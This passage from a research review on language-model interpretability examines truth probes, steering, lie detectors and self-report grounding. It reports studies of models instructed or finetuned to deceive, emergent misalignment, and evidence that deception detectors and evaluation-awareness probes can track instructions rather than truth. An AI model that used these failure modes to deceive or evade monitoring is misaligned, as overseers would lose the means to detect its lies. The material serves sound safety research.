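Galeone and colleagues warn that a low cosine between two directions does not predict that steering will fail. Even for format, a direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that controlled the output. In Llama 3.2-1B, the cosine between the detection and refusal directions was similarly low, at 0.20, yet the model refused every question about an invented entity while answering those about real ones. Galeone and colleagues take this as strong evidence that detecting and acting are separate faculties. But a model that refuses selectively must be using some information about which entities are real, so the measured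 direction more likely missed the route from that information to the refusal.

In another experiment, the model could neither act on the readable information nor state it reliably. People take different risks after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have realised by closing the position. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated the two kinds of loss, and it also separated them on new prompts. They then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "realised" or towards "paper".

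When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether an outcome was realised or on paper, it was right 52% of the time, about chance. A probe can therefore find a distinction that does not affect the model's choices or appear in its reports. However, steering also had little effect on these direct answers, raising the share of "realised" from 14.0% to 19.8%, so the intervention may have been too weak to show whether the model uses the distinction. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar gap in models with near-perfect internal knowledge of a task. The best of four methods for correcting their outputs produced no net gain at its standard strength and fixed fewer than a quarter of missed errors at a high strength.

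Reading and writing a concept may also involve different parts of the residual stream. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look at each dimension of the stream separately and record only whether its value is positive or negative. For a concept such as food, they find the dimensions whose signs best distinguish food words from the rest of the vocabulary. They also use the model's output weights to find which signs make food words more likely. Across four models, the rank correlation between a dimension's importance for reading and its importance for writing was only 0.01 to 0.11. Steering with the writing pattern brought a chosen concept into fluent text 60–77% of the time.

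When Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the signs of the reading dimensions during a run, the scores of the concept's words fell. Reversing random dimensions had no such effect, which suggests that the network does use the reading dimensions. They also added the writing pattern inside the attention layers but read the concept from the residual stream, so the two tests differed in location as well as in dimensions. A network that gradually turns a concept into a word would probably use different dimensions at the beginning and end of that process. The two patterns would then be stages of one process, as the curved character count and the number word may be in line breaking.

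### Why failed steering is weak evidence too

In the earlier example with activations $(z, z)$, a researcher who changed only the entry that does not affect behaviour might wrongly conclude that the model does not use $z$.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that something like this happens in trained networks. Jiang removed one probe's direction from the activations and then trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs with small models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. The intervention had removed hardly any of the information, so its effect on the model could not show whether the model needed that information.

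Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until, wherever possible, no linear probe could beat chance. Deleting the whole resulting subspace reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size. On one task, removing a single direction had reduced one of these models' accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the full subspace eliminated almost all of it. A negligible effect from removing one direction is therefore compatible with complete dependence on the information. The tasks were simple, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and the models had trained specifically on them, so the experiment does not show that larger models use everything a probe can read.

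The effect of steering can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer changed the activations there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model behaved as before. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output. Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer and only at the last token.

Roy and colleagues did much the same in their seven models, adding a direction derived from the probe at one layer and one token position. They tried six strengths, and no wrong answer became correct in any model. They acknowledge that a broader intervention might succeed. But a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones across hundreds of questions could hardly supply a specific answer, such as the name of the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. At best it might make the model more cautious, which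 the correction rate would not measure.

Other interventions do show that models use information that probes can read. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along their "true" direction just before the last part of statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". This changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random one, and the effect was almost three times as large as with a difference-in-means direction (0.439 against 0.155 on a standardised scale). Minder and colleagues made a model switch between the real capital of France and a false one given in its prompt. The Anthropic team changed a model's internal representation of an animal it had not named, which changed the number of legs in its answer. Some states that probes can read clearly help to produce what a model says, so the sceptics' argument cannot support a general claim that probes find only unused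 information.

### Which claims of separate copies survive

The sceptical argument most weakens claims that rest on probes alone, including the one based on the low cosine between accuracy and stated confidence. The results on unanswerable questions, invented places and paper losses are no better as evidence for two representations. In each case, researchers found readable information that did not control one kind of output, but they did not find a second state with the same content that controlled the report.

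This objection does not apply to the experiments on line length and on the language of a passage, which do not depend on a probe outperforming the model, though the limits described earlier still hold. Line breaking remains the best candidate for separate copies, because interventions have shown that the curved count and the number word each affect their own task, though in different models. An experiment that changes each of them in turn in the same network is still needed.

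These objections also don't apply to the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny knowing the user's gender, because the models' translations show that they use it. But these models support a narrower conclusion, since either a second representation that encodes "unknown" or a selector that blocks the only representation could produce the denial.

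## Does asking a question, or asking for a lie, change the representation?

If a model uses the same representation of truth for every report, a truth direction found while it reads a sentence should still separate true statements from false ones when someone questions the model, tells it to lie or gives it a role. In several experiments such directions stop working, and in some they reverse, classifying true statements as false and vice versa. This could be because the model changed what it represents as true, because it still represents the truth but answers from it differently, or because the direction was tracking something other than truth all along.

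A question that follows a statement cannot change the statement's activations, because tokens cannot attend to later text. It can affect only the positions after the statement. An instruction that comes before the statement can affect how the model processes it.

### Reading a statement and judging it

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In one condition the statement stood alone, and in another it came between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a linear probe for each condition at every layer, on the last token of the prompt.

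| Statements | Cosine between the two directions | Transfer from bare to questioned statements |
|---|---|---|
| One or two facts, including negated ones | Low, and close to zero at some depths | Sharp drops at particular layers for single and negated facts |
| Counts, such as how many of five cities are in Germany | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | A large loss throughout |
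| Arithmetic with one to three operations | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | A moderate loss, largest at layer 12 |

The loss at layer 12 occurred on one-operation sums, where the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even on bare statements. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other.

The early layers reveal little about truth in either condition. A probe trained on bare facts was almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations in a similar way.

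The control experiments are more informative than the main result. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. But when Poulis and colleagues kept the question and removed "Answer", the direction was again closely aligned with the one from bare statements. Asking whether a statement is correct therefore seems to have little effect on how the model represents its truth at the end of the statement. An irrelevant opening ("Green table running bright.") with "Answer:" at the end also changed the direction, though less than the question and "Answer:" did together.

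A likely explanation is that the model is preparing a reply at "Answer:", so a probe there can detect the planned "yes" or "no". This would also explain why questioning improved transfer between subjects, since a planned "yes" could be represented the same way for a sum and a fact. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts when the statements stood alone, but averaged 0.96 when the prompts asked for a judgment. Poulis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and in the Gemma models they studied, questioning helped transfer from the counting tasks instead.

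### Other sentences in the context

A truth direction should sometimes respond to context, because earlier sentences can be evidence for later ones. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a science question, premises and a proposed answer. For example, the premise that December falls in New York's winter supports the answer that New York has its shortest days in December. They trained probes on inputs without premises, then tested them with premises added. In Llama2-7b, one probe's average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for answers the premises supported, and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted.

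However, random characters and unrelated premises each changed the same probe's output about as much as the real premises did. Training the probe with premises present roughly halved these errors. The probe's output therefore reflects both a real inference and a general sensitivity to whatever comes before the statement.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the premises' activations towards "false" in Llama2-13b. Answers that the premises supported then moved towards "false" by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that the premises contradicted moved towards "true". This is evidence that the model uses something along the direction when it draws inferences. It is also one of the few results in this area where a change in the probe's output looks like an ordinary change of belief.

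Noël's study of probes for evaluation awareness shows how much a probe's results can depend on the prompt. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on which description of ordinary use was contrasted with the same announcement of a test. Of 36 pairs of wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Testing more items would hardly help, because different wordings rank the models differently. Noël criticizes the measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

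### Telling a model to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" after telling them to be truthful, telling them to be deceptive, or giving neither instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97% of simple statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to deceive. Linear probes could predict the model's answer from its activations in all three conditions.

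Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. The average features were nearly the same under truthful and neutral instructions, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but differed sharply under deceptive instructions, mostly between layers 10 and 16. The researchers conclude that deceptive instructions reshape the model's internal truth axis.

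This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They averaged the features over a whole dataset of true and false statements, so the shift may show only that the model represents the instruction to deceive. The probes can't settle this either, because when a model obeys an instruction to answer falsely, its answer is the reverse of the truth, and a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with the sign changed. If anything, the probes' success suggests that the truth is still readable. Long and colleagues likewise propose that the model keeps the fact and switches the answer in later layers, but they did not test this with interventions.

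### The aliasing problem

Jayabahu shows how a probe can appear to find that the truth has disappeared when it hasn't. In the game described earlier, a model should report an access flag truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If the model always obeys, there are four cases:

| Who asks | True flag | Answer the game prescribes | Told to deceive? | Answer false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | No | No |
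| Ally | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on allies, where the model's answers are trustworthy. In those two rows the true flag and the prescribed answer are identical, so the labels are the same whichever one the researcher means to study. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The researcher then tests the probe on rivals, where the two labels are opposites. If the probe has learned the flag it will score near 1, and if it has learned the prescribed answer it will score near 0. For any probe, the two scores on rival trials must add up to one:

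$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{flag}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1$$

A score near zero therefore does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth. In the version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu trained to deceive every rival, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the true flag at the final layer, equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

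The last two columns of the table create the same problem for lie detectors. "Told to deceive" and "answer false" agree in all four rows, so adding rivals to the training data does not separate them. Only cases where the model disobeys can do that, or cases where the researcher writes the answer. If a model lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ when told to be honest and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ when told to deceive, and researchers use both instructions equally often, the two labels agree at a rate of

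$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

For example, if the lying rates are 5% and 80%, the labels agree in 87.5% of cases, and only the remaining 12.5% can show which label the probe has learned.

The way some detectors are trained makes this worse. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), each training sentence appears after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive. Since the sentence does not change, the probe can learn only about the instruction and its effects. The choice of training facts explained 2.5% of the variance in these probes' performance, while Jayabahu cites 70.6% for the choice of instructions. When Jayabahu inserted replies that made no claim about the flag, probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

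Retraining a probe for each prompt can also falsely suggest that some wordings reverse the representation of truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on allies for each one. These probes' scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another wording and left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For the wording with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

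Retraining a probe sometimes works better than leaving it unchanged. A probe trained on prompts that stated the flag scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the flag by comparing two quantities, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Those retrained probes were on the deeper layers, which is some evidence that they read an inference rather than a copy of the prompt.

The result shows that the truth was still available, but not that the model used it. Steering the deceptive Gemma model along the better truth direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that was only told to deceive, steering along the direction from the probe trained on allies changed the answers much more. That direction may be closer to whatever selects the answer, but steering every trial the same way could also make the model favour one answer.

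### Speaking as someone with false beliefs

Role-play has the same confound, because a model told to be a flat-earther is following instructions when it denies that the earth is round. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers when playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with the ordinary assistant's answers to the same questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes distinguished the false answers from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but the character's prompt alone was enough to identify every false answer.

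The team then placed both answers after the character's prompt. The score of the probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the activations when the model is asked whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Another probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, though a few hardly changed. In this setting, the true answer is unlikely and also goes against the prompt. To test for obedience directly, the team asked the model to give the answers to simple sums in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception had given reversed scores on other tests.

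They also trained a new probe on examples that included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers came after the character's prompt. So Llama 3.3 70B still carries information about which answer is true while it plays a character who would deny it. Other confounds probably remain, because on Gemma 4 31B one of the earlier probes passed all three of their tests for confounds but scored only 0.171 under the character's prompt.

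Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, but their result was less reassuring. They first found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers, but it reversed when they told the model that it was "opposite day". They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, which should prevent the probe from tracking only the expected answer. The new direction still reversed on some questions during longer role-play. In one conversation, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero and the probe reversed on them, while results on general science questions changed little.

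Two details suggest role-play rather than a lasting change of belief, as Lampinen and colleagues also conclude. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped with each speaker. A science-fiction story written at the user's request also changed the direction much less than a conversation in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. The researchers took the measurement after inserting "Yes" or "No" as the answer, so the probe may have measured how well that answer fitted the current role. Training on opposite day removes only one way of tracking the expected answer. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, so their probe's success does not show that it would work in a long conversation.

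### Roles compared with broader misbehaviour

Finetuning can have a larger effect than a prompt. In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares models with emergent misalignment to models trained to play historical figures. One test statement for Darwin was the false claim, widely accepted in his time, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

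They scaled the probe's output so that 0 was the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones, and measured how far training moved false claims towards 1. They also had the model assert false claims, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
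|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting the model to play the character also changed what it said but didn't change the probe's output much. The last column is closest to the operational definition of knowing, since it measures whether the model relies on a claim when answering another question. By that measure, ordinary character training changes what a model says much more than what it knows, while the other two methods seem to change both.

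The comparison has weaknesses. The 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, while the figures for characters come from mistaken ideas about science and history. A truth probe may respond to the approval in an endorsement as well as to belief. Even a shift of 0.28 is less than a third of the distance from false to true. However, neutral statements hardly moved under emergent misalignment, and less training cannot explain the characters' weaker effect, because the gap remained when Sturgeon and colleagues gave both the same amount of training.

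Finetuning also rotates the truth direction, which could make the original probe misleading, so the team trained a new probe for each finetuned model. After emergent misalignment, the cosine between the original and new directions was about 0.58, and the original probe showed a shift as large as the new probe's or larger. After Open Character Training, the average cosine was only 0.40, but the shift towards "true" was smaller than after emergent misalignment. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor measure of how far beliefs have changed.

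### Ratings that disturb what they measure

Asking a model about its own state can also change a probe's reading. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, they asked it after every reply to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns.

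They read each probe over the reply before the question, and again at the token where the model was about to give its rating. For comparison, they read it at the same point in an ordinary turn, where the user had continued the conversation. The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the ordinary turn. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by the same amount, so the shift was caused by being asked for a number in this format rather than about feelings.

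The models' ratings were more closely related to their internal state after the question had shifted it than to their state before the question. Where the probe readings had a significant positive association with the ratings, they explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings when taken before the question and 13.6% when taken after it. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average, while the models' ratings of them rose.

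Asking does not destroy the original state, because the activations from the earlier reply are still there for the model to attend to. However, Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the model uses them when it produces the rating. This differs from the confidence experiments on Gemma 3 27B, in which the model stored information just after its answer and later retrieved it. A weakness of the reading after the question is that it may partly reflect the chosen number, since it comes from the same computation that produces the rating.

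### Belief, readout or probe

A change in belief should affect more than the answer to a direct question. If the model still uses the old fact in other tasks, the change is in the readout. If a better probe finds the old fact in the same activations, the original probe missed it.

| Explanation | Results that fit it best | What would strengthen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Relevant premises; emergent misalignment; Open Character Training on the larger model | Steering the truth direction back restores both the answers and the later reasoning |
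| Changed readout | Questions ending in "Answer:"; instructions to lie; prompted characters and light character training | Other behaviour still depends on the true fact while the model denies it |
| Faulty probe | Reversed scores from probes trained only on honest answers; lie detectors that track obedience; effects of random characters and prompt wording | The corrected probe also works in settings unlike its training data |

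The reversals during long role-play could belong in either of the last two rows, since nobody has shown that the model uses the direction that reversed. The numeric ratings best fit a changed readout, but the original state may never have influenced the rating.

These results rule out the same direction predicting truth at every position and under every instruction. That was a simple version of the view that one state serves both knowing and reporting, and the results do not refute the view itself. The truth stays readable in a model's activations when it lies on instruction, which could be because the model stores the fact once and uses a separate mechanism to select what to report, or because it stores two copies of the fact.

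## When does a self-report depend on the state it describes?

If a model can use the same representation both to apply a fact and to report it, that sharing might be built into the network or might depend on training. Researchers can investigate this with models' self-reports, by changing the state a report describes and checking whether the report changes too.

A self-report is grounded only if it causally depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. An accurate report may not meet this condition. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

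### Right by another route

Suppose a model learns to choose cheap hotels from training data that also contain the sentence "I care most about price". Its choices and its report will agree because both come from the same data. But if someone altered the model to choose quiet hotels, it might still say that it cares most about price. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, attributes to Morris and Plunkett the worry that a model may build a parallel structure that matches the state without the report depending on the state itself. In the terms used here, the state and the parallel structure are separate copies that agree because they have a common origin.

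Lindsey adds two more criteria for introspection. First, the state must influence the report inside the network, so a model that infers from its own odd replies that something is wrong with it doesn't qualify. Second, the model must register something about its own state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and finish with "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself.

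To test whether self-reports depend on the states they describe, Lindsey injected concepts into the activations of several Claude models. One vector was the difference between activations on text in capital letters and on a control prompt. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 said that it noticed an injected thought, which it associated with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used a suitable layer and strength. Other details in their replies, such as the remark that the thought seemed overly intense, may have had no basis in the activations.

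A report can also be grounded but wrong. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then described it as an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model described the word as intentional. Lindsey had inserted the word both times, so the second report was false, but it depended on the model's earlier internal state.

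Post-training affected these results. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better, although both came from the same pretrained network. How often a model reports an internal state can therefore depend on training that has little to do with that state.

### What a model detects when it detects an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments like these do not establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain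 size would produce accurate reports that depend on the activations, but it would not represent them as its own states.

Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's token embeddings, which no layer has yet processed, and these classifiers predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. Another set of labels came from a probe for ethical violations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels so that its direction no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

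Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model might know that the capital of France is Paris but read a text that says it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model represented each answer and had it predict which of three classes that strength fell into. Llama-3-70B was right 54% of the time about the false answer. A classifier that saw only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", and not the text that created the conflict, was right 55% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties, such as how common the names are, may be enough to predict the strength.

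These controls show that the models didn't need access to their own states to do as well as they did, but the models may still have had such access, since a model could arrive at the same labels with or without it.

Concept injection meets the first condition because the text is the same with and without the injection. But "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials where they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no change, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed.

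This is good evidence that the models weren't recognising interventions on their activations as such, but much weaker evidence against grounding. If a model answers yes because its internal state is unusual, the answer still depends on that state, even if the model cannot tell what made it unusual. Singh and colleagues also think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

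### From an internal change to a report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced how a network turns an injection into a report. The researchers showed three open models a list of ten tokens, injected a concept at one token or at none, and asked the model to give the affected token's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. Qwen3-4B located 54% of injections, LLaMA-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the list, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random. The rates would be lower for concepts in general, because the researchers had selected the ones that worked best in a preliminary search.

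When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size, the models reported a position about as often as they did without an injection, with a difference of less than one percentage point. A rule that responds to any large disturbance therefore cannot explain the results, though one that responds to a recognisable concept in the wrong place still could. In another control, they replaced a token in the list with the concept's word and injected nothing, and the models rarely picked it out. This does not exclude such a rule, because a new word is hardly out of place in a list of assorted tokens.

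Two groups of attention heads influence different parts of the self-report. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3–4% of the total, influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names. To separate these roles, an experiment gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads their outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3–5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried information about a position.

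The network can therefore contain information about a change without reporting it, which fits the idea of a store with a separate selector. This also answers part of the objection from Singh and colleagues, because the report is not a direct translation of the injected vector into a label. Whether the gate heads represent anything about the model's own state is less clear. They might only pass on a signal that something in the context doesn't fit.

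The models located some concepts much more accurately than others. Well-located concepts changed what the gate heads read slightly more than poorly located ones did, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22. In every model, the two groups differed more in how strongly the heads' queries picked up the change, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80. Whether a state reaches a report may therefore depend on whether the reporting heads can read its form. Training that changes a state's form or location could then make it reportable.

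### Learning a preference before being able to state it

Atkinson and colleagues observed such a change. They trained models to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine or Prometheus booking a hotel. Each character had a hidden list of five random weights, $p$, between −100 and 100. The value of an option $x$ to the character is

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

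where the fraction puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose only two attributes differ, and Prometheus has a weight of 50 for room size and −100 for noise. A hotel that scores 0.8 for size and 0.6 for noise is worth 40 − 60 = −20. One that scores 0.4 and 0.1 is worth 20 − 10 = 10, so Prometheus prefers the smaller, quieter hotel.

The models saw only pairs of options and the right choice between them. Nothing in the training stated the weights, and because the weights were random, common sense could not supply them. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model to state the five weights. They then compared the true weights $p$, the weights $\hat{p}$ that best explained the model's choices, and the weights $\tilde{p}$ that it stated:

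$$\text{choice score} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, p), \qquad \text{report score} = \text{corr}(\hat{p}, \tilde{p})$$

The report score compares what the model says with what it actually does, whether or not it has learned the intended preference.

At step 1,000 of training, Qwen3-32B had a choice score of 0.82 but a report score of only 0.25. By step 3,000, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83. Its reports had become much more accurate, although none of the training examples included a request for a report.

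Before they were trained on random preferences, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their preferences more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Most people want a quiet hotel, for example, so a model could choose one and report that quiet matters without either output depending on the other. After the training, the reports no longer matched the choices, and only the 32B model, the one exception among the five sizes tested, began to recover the match.

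### Where the preference is stored

The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the layers of a frozen model. By switching off the adapter in successive layers, the researchers found that the preference information appeared five to six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They suggest that the model already had the machinery for putting information into words, and could report its preferences once they were stored early enough for this machinery to use them. On this account, a preference that appears later in the network can still determine the choice, but the model can't report it.

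An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports this explanation. With adapters on all 40 layers, the model learned to choose but could not report accurately. Restricting the adapter to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate. Training fewer weights does not by itself explain the improvement, because adapters restricted to the later layers gave report scores of about zero or below. This is the most direct evidence that where a preference is located affects whether the model can report it.

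The delay may be specific to Qwen. In Google's Gemma-4, either the choice and report scores rose together or the report score stayed low. Only some runs of the 31B version produced accurate reports, but the accurate model that the researchers examined also stored its preferences in earlier layers.

When Qwen3-32B could write out its reasoning before reporting, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training, possibly because it generated some hypothetical choices and inferred its preference weights from them. Such a report would depend on the preference, but through the model's own text, so it would not meet Lindsey's requirement that the influence stay inside the network.

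### Whether the same weights produce both outputs

To compare the mechanisms behind choosing and reporting, Atkinson and colleagues froze an early and a late version of Qwen3-32B and trained a small second adapter on top of each, using the same data about a single new character. They kept 32 pairs of the resulting models in which both chose well but only the one built on the late version reported well. The average attribution similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The adapter contributed most to reporting at layer 38 in both groups, but its contribution to choosing peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and at layer 49 in the others.

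To check the attribution scores, the researchers ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share. This makes it much more likely that the two tasks use the same stored preference.

An important weakness of this comparison is that every accurate reporter was built on the late version of the model and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the difference in similarity could come from something else that changed between the two. Atkinson and colleagues also compared 100 characters within the early version, which avoids this problem. There, attribution similarity was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the reports (0.197, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375) and explained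 about 4% of the variance.

The similarity scores of the two groups also overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", a model that gets the right answer through an unrelated process. The study covers only adapters and simple preferences based on the sum of five attributes.

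The 4B and 8B models ended with negative report scores, so the weights they reported tended to be the opposite of the ones they used. This remains unexplained. If their reports were merely disconnected from their preferences, the scores should have been near zero. The 14B model showed a similar pattern when its later layers could change, which may mean that preferences stored in those layers distort the reports.

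### Training a model to describe itself

Direct training on self-reports might only teach a model to repeat the reports it has seen. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A". They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without the hint, and trained it on reports that described its behaviour before training. As training changed the model, some of these reports became out of date. A model that had only memorised them would describe its earlier behaviour.

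The training minimised

$$\text{error on the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{change in behaviour}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term holds the model to its original behaviour. Some change still occurred. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figures were 82% for moral judgments that might depend on who told the story, and 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the explanations instead fitted the original behaviour better.

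Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many layers and positions in the question, which appeared in both the ordinary prompt and the request for an explanation. The effects on the answer correlated with the effects on the explanation at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the behavioural constraint. Some correlation is expected because the model has to understand the question in both tasks. The increase suggests that the constrained training made the explanation depend more on the process that produces the answer. The model might do this by working out what it would answer without the hint, rather than by reading a stored description of itself.

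The link between explanations and behaviour depended on the training data. Guo and colleagues updated the explanations throughout training and made a fixed share of them wrong. The link appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60%. Once established, it extended to new behaviour. When they trained the model to answer questions about invented nonsense, but not to explain those answers, its explanations were still right 90.5% of the time. A model without this training could predict the answers only at chance.

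Geiping trained models to report on states that have an exact correct value, unlike happiness or focus in the numeric self-ratings. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Geiping asked questions such as which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat", and took the correct answer from the same run the model was learning from. The models learned to answer most types of question better than chance. When training changed which expert ranked highest in a layer, the models mostly named the new one.

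The evidence that the models' reports depend on the routing decision itself is mixed. When two experts were almost tied and rounding errors decided between them, the models usually named one of the two but were no better than chance at identifying which one was used. This would happen if the reports came from a separate estimate of the decision, based on similar information. When Geiping forced the network to use a different expert, the reports were still more accurate than chance, unless the replacement was chosen at random.

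### Changing behaviour by training what a model would say

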